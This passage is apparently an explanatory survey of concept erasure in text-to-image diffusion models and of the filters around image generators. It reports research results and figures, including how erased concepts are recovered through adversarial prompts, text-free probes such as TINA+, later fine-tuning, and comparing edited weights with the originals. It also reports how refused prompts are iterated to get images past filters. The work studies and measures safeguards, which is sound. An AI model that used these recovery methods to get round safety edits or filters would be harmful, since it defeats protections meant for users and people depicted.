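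*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that an edited text encoder can be moved to other generators that use the same kind of encoder. Presumably anyone with the weights can put the original encoder back just as easily, so this approach is a poor fit for open releases.

### Erasure on newer generators

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Newer models such as FLUX replace its drawing network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and predict a velocity instead of noise. The older methods still apply in principle. *GEM* (Grebe, Braun and colleagues, 2026) writes the Erased Stable Diffusion target for velocities in the same form.

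In practice, the older methods tend to erase too little or too much. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) tested nudity erasure on FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of the model. Under adversarial attack, the unsafe-output rate was still 69.6% after Erased Stable Diffusion and 59.8% after EraseAnything, a method designed for models of this type. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) reports both failures in a small test on FLUX. Erased Stable Diffusion removed Barack Obama, Van Gogh's style and Mickey Mouse completely but badly distorted Donald Duck. Unified Concept Editing did much less damage but left the erased concepts recognisable in a third of images.

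*FlowErase-RL* lowers the rate to 8.8% with reinforcement learning. The generator draws several pictures for each unsafe prompt, and training favours those that a nudity detector classifies as safe and that match a cleaned-up version of the prompt. Other batches reward good pictures for unrelated prompts, and training shifts towards whichever goal needs more work. The model's pictures matched ordinary captions better after erasure than before, according to an automatic score based on CLIP, but this is weak evidence of real improvement because CLIP also supplied part of the reward.

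GEM trains the model towards a harmless alternative and away from the unwanted concept. Compared with EraseFlow, the previous best method, it lowered the unsafe-output rate by 17 percentage points for nudity and 15 for gore. It also better preserved celebrities it was meant to keep, raising their retention from 17% to 75% in the most favourable comparison. *EraseAnything++* (2026) applies erasure to the video generator Open-Sora as well as to FLUX.

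### The hidden cost to harmless pictures

Researchers usually measure the side effects of erasure with two automatic scores. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a large set of generated images with a reference set, often real photographs. A recognition network turns every image into a list of features, and the score compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

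Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower FID scores are better. FID doesn't use the prompts, so a generator that swapped cats and dogs every time it was asked for one could still score well.

CLIPScore compares an image with its prompt by taking the cosine similarity between their CLIP embeddings, usually multiplied by 100. Because this reduces the comparison to one number, an image can score well even if it shows three vases instead of two, or has their colours swapped.

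In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores have hidden a loss of ability. They retested safety methods with TIFA, which breaks about 4,000 prompts into more than 25,000 questions, such as how many dogs there are or what colour a beak is. A vision-language model answers the questions from the generated image, and the score is the percentage it gets right.

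The table shows part of Yousaf and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.4. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, DES moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts to a distant safe point, and SAGE is their new method. The unsafe-output rate is an average over four sets of adversarial prompts and the sexual prompts in I2P.

| Method | Unsafe-output rate | FID | CLIPScore | TIFA | TIFA, counting only |
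|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 63.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 59.8% | 21.9 | 25.5 | 73.9 | 63.0 |
| MACE | 7.4% | 24.9 | 23.8 | 62.6 | 55.5 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.4% | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 44.5 |
| DES | 1.0% | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 59.3 |
| SAGE | 1.2% | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 61.1 |

DES is the clearest case of a loss that FID and CLIPScore don't show. Its FID is better than the original model's and its CLIPScore is only one point lower, but it loses nearly five points on TIFA and 13 on questions about food. AdvUnlearn has the lowest unsafe-output rate but loses 19 points on counting.

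CLIPScore is less misleading than the paper's title suggests, though. It ranks all ten models in the full comparison in the same order as TIFA, apart from one tie. But a one-point drop in CLIPScore looks negligible when it can mean a substantial loss of detail. FID is worse, because it sometimes improves when the model gets less accurate.

Yousaf and colleagues trace the damage to the embeddings of harmless prompts, which safety training squeezes together. They measure the spread of B prompts as

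S = (1/B) × Σ ‖z_i − z̄‖²

where z_i is one prompt's embedding and z̄ is the average. DES reduces the spread to 80% of its original value and AdvUnlearn to 72%. Training also changes which prompts are close to each other. Before training, "three dogs" might be one of the nearest neighbours of "three golden retrievers", and afterwards a prompt about a cat might take its place. For DES, the categories of question with the most disrupted neighbours lost the most accuracy (a correlation of −0.90).

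SAGE adds two penalties to the DES training objective. The first, max(0, S_original − S_new), applies only if the spread shrinks. The second is 1 minus the correlation between the old and new similarities of neighbouring prompts. Restoring the old neighbourhoods exactly could bring back unsafe associations, so SAGE shifts the new embeddings in the direction of "nudity" before computing the correlation. The result is nearly as safe as DES and recovers most of the lost accuracy. On GenEval, another test of whether images contain the right objects, colours and counts, SAGE scores 59.8, compared with 60.8 for the original model and 36.2 for MACE.

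Adding these penalties restores accuracy, which is better evidence for the diagnosis than the correlation alone. But the diagnosis can't explain every loss, because MACE doesn't change the text encoder and still loses almost 14 points on TIFA. These results also cover only sexual content. The comparison didn't include SafeText, which protects each safe prompt separately, an approach that Yousaf and colleagues blame for disrupting the neighbourhoods. SafeText's low LPIPS scores are encouraging, but they don't show whether the edited model can still generate the right number of objects.

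Broad tests can also miss damage to concepts that closely resemble the erased one. Chatthee and colleagues found that existing methods could preserve everyday scenes fairly well while harming similar subjects, such as Will Smith when Barack Obama was erased. Their method limits how far the erased name can drift from a general category such as "person" and preserved similar subjects better.

### Why erasure fits principles poorly

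Erasure takes a word or short phrase and makes the model less likely to generate images that match it. This suits a ban on something with a name and a distinctive look, such as explicit nudity in an app for children or the face of an actor who has objected. Many of the principles image generators need to follow are not bans of this kind.

Consent is hard to enforce by erasing a concept. Erased Stable Diffusion makes an image less likely the better the concept describes it, but whether someone agreed to appear in a picture isn't visible in the pixels. A developer could erase all nudity, or erase the person, but either would also block acceptable pictures. Erasing the person works only if the model knows their name, so it would do little for a private individual whose photograph a user uploads for editing.

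Context is as much of a problem for concept removal as it is for safety guidance, since a model that can't draw a swastika can't draw one for a history lesson either. Unified Concept Editing could in theory add "a swastika in a museum" to the concepts it preserves, but that would give users an easy way to get the symbol back.

Other harms come from combining harmless concepts. Hu and colleagues note that even a model retrained only on harmless images can produce a harmful image this way. For instance, a model can make a fake photograph of a politician in handcuffs if it can draw politicians and handcuffs, and there are good reasons to draw both.

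Gandikota and colleagues tried erasing more abstract ideas, such as "hate" and "harassment", by applying Unified Concept Editing to the same twenty terms as Safe Latent Diffusion. But their main comparison for this edit counted nudity, so it provides little evidence about hate. It is also unclear what should replace an abstract concept. Chatthee and colleagues point out that even "Barack Obama" could be replaced with "person", "African American" or "U.S. president". *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for erasure methods, describes how the Forget-Me-Not method avoids this choice by making the model ignore the word. But when Tu and colleagues tested Forget-Me-Not, the model could no longer produce recognisable images of any of the celebrities or objects it was supposed to keep.

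Editing the weights does have an advantage for principles about fairness. Stable Diffusion drew women in only 6% of its pictures of CEOs. A critic judging one picture at a time would find nothing wrong, because the bias only shows across many pictures. Unified Concept Editing can correct it directly by adjusting how strongly the model associates a profession's name with each gender. Across 35 professions, the average deviation from an even gender split was 67% before editing and 22% after.

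## Is an erased concept really gone?

An erased concept is usually not completely gone. After most erasure methods, a generator can still draw the concept under some conditions, and later fine-tuning on harmless pictures can bring part of it back. The best methods of 2026 prevent this in many more tests, but their developers have mostly tried them on early versions of Stable Diffusion, erasing one concept at a time.

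### Two explanations for a missing dog

Suppose someone asks an edited model for a dog and gets a landscape. The edit may have removed the model's ability to draw dogs, or it may only have stopped the word "dog" from producing one. The second is possible because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes destruction-based removal from guidance-based avoidance. If the erased concept is "dog", removal makes the model unlikely to draw a dog from any input, while avoidance leaves it able to draw dogs but stops the word "dog" from steering it towards one.

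If an edit has only blocked the word, other inputs should still produce a dog, such as an unusual prompt or a picture that already shows part of one. If the knowledge is gone, those inputs should fail, and related concepts will probably suffer too. The substitute pictures should also help distinguish the two cases. A model that still follows the word but can't draw a dog should keep drawing some similar subject, while a model that ignores the word should produce a mixture of subjects.

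Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten objects and three art styles. Four of the methods are new here:

- RECE repeats the calculation behind Unified Concept Editing to remove embeddings that still produce the concept.
- STEREO searches for prompts that recover the concept and then trains against them.
- Task Vector trains a copy to draw the concept more often, then shifts the original weights the opposite way.
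- Gradient ascent trains the model directly to get worse at the concept.

The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept and, in the last column, how often it recognised unrelated ones. In the "half-drawn" test, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the model with the concept erased ran the rest.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised input | Half-drawn picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
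|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention layers | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, other layers | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
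| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods seem to work with ordinary prompts, but they differ on the other tests. Methods that edit only cross-attention, where the prompt guides the picture, fit the avoidance explanation well. Gradient ascent comes closest to removal, but it also does the most damage to unrelated concepts. The substitute pictures mostly follow the same pattern. Gradient ascent and Task Vector often produced one alternative subject, while Erased Stable Diffusion produced a variety.

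In the half-drawn test, the unfinished picture already contains information about the concept, so a model might complete a dog even if erasure removed most of what it had learned about dogs. The differences between methods are better evidence, because every model continued pictures started by the same original model. Even so, gradient ascent may do well on this test partly because it makes the generator worse overall.

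### How deep does an erasure go?

The two explanations are extremes, and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, treats erasure as a matter of degree. The quantity of interest is

barrier = −log P(the model draws the concept)

which is low if the model still draws the concept often and high if it rarely does. To estimate the barrier, Zhu measures the smallest push during drawing that makes two independent image recognisers agree the concept has returned.

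Zhu then drew 1,500 images from each model using explicit prompts for nudity and counted failures with a different detector.

| Model | Estimated barrier | Images with nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | about 0 | 88.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | about 0 | 85.5% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% |

In all 18 comparisons, which covered nudity and five kinds of object, the method with the higher barrier produced the erased concept less often. Only the ranking is meaningful, though, because a barrier of 224.5 would imply that RECE almost never draws nudity, and it does so in about one in 70 images. Some models with high barriers also produce the erased concept when given a well-chosen text prompt, so a concept can be rare in normal use but easy to recover deliberately.

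Zhu's audit can also guide repairs. In Unified Concept Editing's model, an extra edit based on the audit's findings reduced nudity from 16.2% of images to none of 1,500. Most of that gain didn't require the audit, because the same number of edits in random directions reduced the rate to 1.4%. The audit helped more with a model that RECE had edited to erase churches. The guided edit cut its failure rate from 7.1% to 2.1%, while random edits raised it to 8.8%.

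### Looking for traces inside the model

A more direct approach is to examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a picture. Single activations rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites them as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

features = TopK(ReLU(W_e (h − b) + b_e))

reconstruction = W_d × features + b

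Here h is a list of activations, the W matrices and b terms are learned, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest values. Training minimises the squared difference between h and its reconstruction. Because only a few features are active at once, each is more likely to correspond to something recognisable, such as fur.

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 with K = 32. They identified features that responded to the concept before erasure but only weakly afterwards by comparing the original and erased models on pairs of prompts. Each pair described the same scene but swapped the concept for something similar, such as a cat for a dog. They then restored the original response on a few dozen of those features while the erased model generated new scenes, and did the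 same with random features as a control.

The audit covered 67 combinations of erasure method and concept, and the concept returned in 40 of them. It returned in 26 of the 28 combinations involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving art styles or copyrighted characters and logos. The detector found nudity in 48–77% of test images, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6% for random features.

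These results probably overstate how easily concepts return. The researchers ran each audit with two rules for choosing where to intervene and counted the better result. On their own, the rules succeeded in 22 and 37 cases. In a fresh test on cats erased with Unified Concept Editing, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images (15%), compared with 76% in the main experiment. Detectors also accepted some pictures that had cat fur but no cat. On the newer generator FLUX.1 Schnell, the one combination tested gave 11 detections out of 48, slightly more than the 8 for random features.

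More fundamentally, the restored response comes from the original model, and it can make the erased model draw the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues therefore conclude that an erased model can still respond to the concept, but they leave open how much of it the model retains. This seems right to me, because a model that can turn a supplied signal into a picture of a cat has kept some of what it needs to draw cats, but perhaps not enough to draw one without that signal.

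### Does erasure survive fine-tuning?

People who download an open generator often fine-tune it, for example to draw their own dog. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested whether this undoes an erasure. They erased a concept from Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned the model for 200 steps on four pictures of a dog, and then checked whether the concept had returned.

The table gives unsafe-output rates for nudity before and after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a common personalisation method. Co-Erasing erases a concept using example images as well as text, ResAlign simulates later fine-tuning during erasure, and SHACE is Li and colleagues' own method.

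| Method | Ordinary prompts, before | After | Adversarial prompts, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Concept Editing | 28% | 54% | 86% | 89% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 44% | 50% | 76% | 91% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 12% | 77% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 38% | 38% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 14% | 26% |

Co-Erasing performs very well before fine-tuning but loses most of its protection afterwards, so a test at release can be badly misleading. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the detector also counted bare feet, armpits and bellies as failures. Fine-tuning did less to bring back Van Gogh's style. With ordinary prompts, Erased Stable Diffusion's rate rose from 2% to 8%, while Unified Concept Editing's stayed at 2%.

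Li and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Some heads barely change when people fine-tune the original model, and after erasure they end up closer to their original behaviour than other heads. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged, so erasure has to alter other parts of the model.

Protecting heads clearly helps: after fine-tuning, the rate for an erased gun rose from 0% to 34% without protection, compared with 6% for SHACE. But protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, kept the rate at 4%. SHACE did better against adversarial prompts, though most of that advantage existed before fine-tuning, so the choice of heads may matter less for persistence than the theory suggests. SHACE also doesn't guarantee that a concept will stay erased if someone deliberately retrains the model on it.

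### What newer methods gain

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Erasing the word "nudity" also affects "naked", whose noise prediction is similar, but has little effect on "sexual" or "erotic". AEGIS searches for an embedding near the centre of this whole group of meanings and steers the model away from it. It also pulls the weights back towards their original values when erasure would damage unrelated abilities.

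Under three kinds of adversarial prompt, AEGIS reduced the unsafe-output rate for nudity to 12.1%, 8.5% and 3.5%. The rates were 45.8%, 14.1% and 7.0% for STEREO, and between 70% and 88% for Erased Stable Diffusion. AEGIS's image-quality scores stayed close to the original model's, although those scores can miss a loss of detail. All three attacks work through the prompt, so they can't show whether AEGIS removes the model's ability to draw nudity or only blocks more of the words for it.

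*VisualErase* tries to remove the ability itself. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, pair each picture of the concept with an edited copy that lacks it, for instance by adding clothes. They add noise to the original picture and train the model to recover the edited copy. In a diffusion model, a noise prediction implies a clean picture:

clean picture = (noisy picture − σ × predicted noise) / α

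where α and σ are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture. Setting the clean picture equal to the edited copy gives the training target:

target noise = (noisy picture − α × edited copy) / σ

The model learns this target both with the prompt and with no prompt. A further penalty keeps its predictions for the edited copies close to the original model's, which protects general image quality.

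Xiang and colleagues tested erasure with TINA+, a probe that tries to recover a concept without any text. TINA+ recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of attempts when they had trained only the model's prompted prediction, and in none when they had trained the unprompted prediction too. This is some of the clearest evidence for the avoidance explanation, because it shows that a model can stop responding to a concept's name and still be able to draw the concept.

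STEREO has the same gap. It blocked nearly every prompt-based attack, but TINA+ still recovered Taylor Swift's face in 94% of attempts and nudity in 47.5%. The nudity rate for the unedited model was slightly lower, at 42.4%. Across seven attacks, the highest recovery rates against VisualErase were 0% for Van Gogh's style, 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity.

VisualErase's results call for caution because some of the same researchers developed the TINA+ probe. A probe from another group would be a stronger test. VisualErase also sometimes replaces nudity with a blur instead of clothing. The main experiments cover only three concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They don't test later fine-tuning, where Co-Erasing failed.

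Complete suppression can also be a bad sign. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that a method called SAeUron erased its targets 100% of the time, but its average CLIP score fell from 25.8 to 14.1. The paper's own method, CeFlune, erased its targets 96.8% of the time and scored 24.6.

### An edit can reveal what it removed

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* that comparing an edited model's weights with the original's can reveal which concepts the developer erased, and how many. The analysis takes seconds and doesn't require generating any images.

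Deng and colleagues identified the erased objects in at least 94% of models for every image generator and method tested, including versions of FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, and in at least 90% of models for two video generators. They counted a result as correct only if it named every erased concept and no others.

This matters most when the list is sensitive. If a developer erases the faces of people who asked for protection, the release could expose who asked. The analysis can find only concepts in the vocabulary it searches, so the risk is greater for people whose names someone would think to include. The analysis also needs both sets of weights, which users of a hosted product don't have.

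### When imperfect erasure is still useful

A developer could reasonably reply that erasure doesn't have to be perfect. Making harmful pictures harder to produce deters casual misuse and prevents accidents, and users of a hosted product can't inspect or retrain the model.

Much of this reply holds for hosted products, because customers lack the access needed for the sparse autoencoder audit, the comparison of weights and unauthorised fine-tuning. Prompt-based attacks remain a problem, because some require only sending prompts and seeing the results. Letting users upload pictures creates another weakness. Lu and colleagues found that a Task Vector model with Van Gogh's style erased could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night* recognisably, even though it resisted searches for a prompt that would recover the style. A provider that offers fine-tuning would also need to test each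 customised model again.

For openly released models, how much protection erasure offers depends on whether the original model is public. Anyone who wants to misuse Stable Diffusion 1.4 can download the unedited version, so erasing a concept from a copy mainly helps people who don't want to see that content. Erasure offers more protection if the developer applies it before release and never publishes the original. To restore the concept, someone would then have to find suitable data and retrain the model, which may not take much effort. Users could also weaken the protection by accident when they fine-tune the model on something harmless.

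Even a perfect erasure would teach a generator a principle only in a narrow sense. A chatbot trained with Constitutional AI can retain information about how people break into wifi networks and still explain why it won't help someone do it. Erasing a concept from an image generator makes it produce pictures of that concept less often, but doesn't help it distinguish acceptable uses from harmful ones. Destroying the concept completely would also disable safety guidance, which needs the model's representation of a concept to steer away from it.

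## What do filters around the model catch and miss?

Companies that offer image generators to the public usually add filters, separate programs that keep unsafe pictures out of the training data, refuse harmful requests or block finished pictures. In OpenAI's own tests from September 2026, only about 1% of prompts written to produce a violating image got one past the filters. But filters also block harmless pictures, and they miss some kinds of harm much more often than others. Blocking a harmful picture also doesn't make the generator less likely to produce another.

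### Three places for a filter

A developer can start by filtering the training data. Runway, which makes video generators, lists three tools in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it uses to keep sexual content out of its training data: hash matching, classifiers and moderation by language models. Hash matching computes a fingerprint of each picture and looks it up in a list of fingerprints from known abuse material. A classifier estimates how likely a picture is to be unsafe, so it can also catch pictures that nobody has catalogued. Hash matching works on training data and users' uploads, but it is nearly useless on a generator's output because every picture is new.

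False alarms matter little at this stage, since a developer with billions of pictures can throw away some harmless ones and still have plenty left. Misses are harder to avoid. If 1% of a billion pictures are unsafe and a filter catches 95% of those, 500,000 remain. The developer also has to train the generator again to correct a mistake.

Stable Diffusion 2.0, an early example of a model trained on filtered data, produced about half as many images with exposed body parts as version 1.4 did on the I2P prompts. Erased Stable Diffusion, made by editing version 1.4, achieved a larger reduction.

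The second place for a filter is the request, including any pictures the user uploads. Stopping a harmful image here takes the least compute, because the generator hasn't drawn anything yet. But this is also where there is the least information about the result, since prompts that look harmless can still lead to unsafe pictures.

The last place is the finished picture. The first public version of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, came with a simple safety checker of this kind. It used CLIP to turn the picture into a list of numbers and compared that list with stored ones for a few sexual concepts. It blocked the picture if, for any concept,

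cosine similarity(picture, concept) > threshold for that concept

The user then got a black image. The checker had no stored concept for gore or hate symbols, so it let them through. It also had no way to account for the picture's purpose.

### The safety stack around ChatGPT Images

Current products combine several filters into a safety stack. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes one that checks each image up to three times:

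1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them.
2. If the request gets through, a monitor examines the text and any uploaded images before the generator starts.
3. The same monitor examines the finished picture before the user sees it.

The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies and the intent behind a prompt. It considers uploaded images and text together, because an image and a text that are each harmless alone can be harmful in combination. For example, "Put this person behind bars" is a joke if the photograph is a selfie, but could be defamation if it shows a business rival.

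OpenAI also filters the training data and uses automated systems and people to review conversations afterward. It suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. These reviews can reveal misuse that no check on a single picture would, such as a user asking for a dangerous diagram one small part at a time.

Diagrams get special attention because an image generator that can draw text can also give instructions. To test this, OpenAI took biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models and had the generators draw their working and final answers. The generators stayed below the level that OpenAI classifies as high risk, but the company applies its safeguards against biological misuse anyway. It reports that the monitor's recall and precision on such images are comparable to those of its text filters, but gives no figures.

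### How much gets through

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce violating images. Images 2.5 comes in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. The table shows the results for Sunburst, with the older Images 2.0 for comparison.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Unsafe image shown, Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |
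| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 2.08% |

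In most categories, prompts usually produce a safe picture. Sexual content is the exception, and the filters block nearly nine in ten of those prompts. The system therefore depends on its filters far more for sexual content than for any other category.

The filters do worst on wrongdoing, which covers help with violent and nonviolent crimes. Of the wrongdoing prompts that didn't produce a safe picture, about 22% produced an unsafe one that the user would have seen. For sexual content, the figure is 0.6%. One likely reason is that nudity is easier to recognize than whether a picture would help someone commit a crime, which takes knowledge of the crime to judge.

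These percentages don't measure the filters' recall, though, because "blocked" includes both requests that the system refused at the start and finished pictures that the monitor stopped. Some of the refused requests might have produced safe pictures. The results also don't show which of the three checks blocked the most, so they can't be used to tell how well the monitor judges pictures.

The improvement over Images 2.0 is uncertain too. OpenAI already used input and output checks with that version, so the comparison reflects changes to the generator as well as to the filters. The overall rise in safe pictures, from 75.2% to 77.0%, is statistically significant, but none of the differences in unsafe images shown is significant.

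Small numbers are probably the reason. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages for sexual content would fit a set of 193, with four unsafe images shown by the old system and one by the new. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which the two systems had different outcomes. In the best case for the new system, it fixed three prompts and made none worse. If each of the three were equally likely to go either way, the probability of a result this one-sided would be

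2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

That is far above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The fall in extremism from 2.56% to zero could come from a single image, since the percentages are consistent with as few as 39 prompts.

OpenAI acknowledges two further limits of the test. Automated judges labelled the images and may have made mistakes, and the prompts were fixed in advance. A determined user can change a prompt after each refusal, so the rate for such users could be well above 1%. The rate for ordinary users is surely far lower, because few are trying to get a violating image.

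### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

Violating images are rare in ordinary use, which makes filtering harder. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools.

Suppose that a product makes 500 million images a day and that 1 in 10,000 breaks the rules. Suppose also that its filter has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of harmless images. (These rates are made up, because OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones.) Each day there are 50,000 violating images, of which the filter catches 45,000. It also flags about 5 million harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged images that really are violating, is then

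45,000 / (45,000 + 5,000,000) ≈ 0.9%

More than 99% of the people whose pictures it blocks have done nothing wrong, and 5,000 violating images a day still get through.

In general, if p is the share of images that are violating, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

When p is tiny, the false-alarm rate matters most. Raising recall from 90% to 100% in this example would lift precision only from about 0.9% to 1.0%. To reach 50% precision, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one harmless image in 11,000.

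In a typical laboratory test, where half the images might be violating, the same filter's precision would be 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 99%. So a precision figure means little unless the developer also reports the share of violating images in the test.

Adding more filters can help or hurt, depending on how they combine. In OpenAI's stack, any one check can block an image. If three checks each missed 10% of violating images and made their mistakes independently, only 0.1% would get past all of them. But if each check also wrongly blocked 1% of harmless images, the three together would block nearly 3% of them, or about 15 million a day.

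A second filter can instead check what the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would clear 99% of the 5 million false alarms and keep 40,500 of the 45,000 correct flags. Precision would rise to about 45%, while recall would fall to 81%. Real filters often misclassify the same pictures, so either arrangement would help less than it would if their mistakes were independent.

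### A classifier with published error rates

Developers rarely publish how accurate their filters are, and this has been especially true of classifiers for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI (2026) released a model card for a new classifier of this kind on 16 November. It built the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects reports of such material, and offers it free to organisations it has vetted.

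Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, on images users had uploaded, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The flagged images were also about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second result follows from the first, because finding the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags multiplies the precision by 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. Neither result gives the precision itself, which might have risen from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 77%.

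Three companies that tried the classifier early reported their own figures:

- At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is a measure of precision, but only for the images about which the classifier was most certain.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This is a measure of recall for one kind of material.
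- At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier's accuracy.

The 72% precision isn't comparable with the 0.9% in the made-up example. A company can raise precision by acting only on the most certain flags, though it then misses more abuse, and abusive images may be more common on some services than on others. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) points out that OpenAI's card explains how precision can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. ROOST makes free software for reviewing and reporting flagged images, and OpenAI requires organisations to be able to do both before they can use the classifier.

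Average recall can also hide large differences between groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images labelled as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the model card. Its miss rate for Black children was therefore about 2.5 to 4 times as high as for the other groups. According to ROOST, the classifier also did worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't yet tested it on video.

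Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the gap, because no other developer of such a classifier has released comparable figures, and other classifiers may be just as uneven. They aren't entirely disinterested, since one of them works at ROOST, a partner in the launch. But their argument seems right to me, because without the breakdown, a company using the classifier would have no reason to look more carefully at the images it is most likely to miss.

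### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal happens when a system blocks a request it should have allowed. OpenAI's results for Images 2.5 can't show how common this is, because every prompt in the test was meant to cause harm. A system that refused everything would show no unsafe images and score perfectly on blocking. Only the share of safe pictures would reveal the problem, and that figure doesn't measure how the system handles harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

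Such requests are common. A nurse might want a drawing of a wound, a museum might want a poster about propaganda, and a novelist might want a battle scene for a book cover. OpenAI's policy can allow pictures like these, but a filter that checks only for blood or swastikas will block them.

When OpenAI evaluates its filters, it used to check whether a picture matched a category in its list of harms. It now puts more weight on whether the outcome would really be harmful, which may help. A first-aid poster might count as gore under the old standard but shouldn't under the new one. A fair test would score filters on many borderline but acceptable requests as well as harmful ones, to show when a stricter filter blocks more harmful requests but also more acceptable ones.

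The right balance also differs between harms. For suspected child sexual abuse, it makes sense to accept a fair number of false alarms and have trained people check them. Nobody could review 5 million pictures a day blocked for violence, so a violence filter has to be right far more often on its own.

### What a filter can't see

Some harms aren't visible at any of the three checkpoints. A realistic picture of a politician at a petrol station may break no rule until someone posts it with a false caption. OpenAI names more convincing deepfakes as the main new risk of Images 2.5. It responds partly by attaching metadata in the standard C2PA format, which records where a file came from, and adding SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks help people recognise a picture as AI-generated after it has left the product, but they don't prevent the generator from producing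 it.

Consent is as much of a problem for filters as it is for concept erasure. The safest rule is to block certain edits to photographs of anyone, but this also stops people from making those edits to photographs of themselves.

### The generator learns nothing

OpenAI's monitor performs the first two steps of critique-and-revise by analyzing the picture and checking it against a written policy. It blocks a violating picture instead of revising it, and the generator's weights don't change, so the same prompt and starting noise would produce the same picture again. OpenAI describes retraining its safety classifier using the feedback it collects, which improves the filter, but it describes no similar training for the generator.

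Filtering the training data does affect the generator, but only by removing examples. Like concept erasure, it doesn't teach the model when a gory picture is acceptable.

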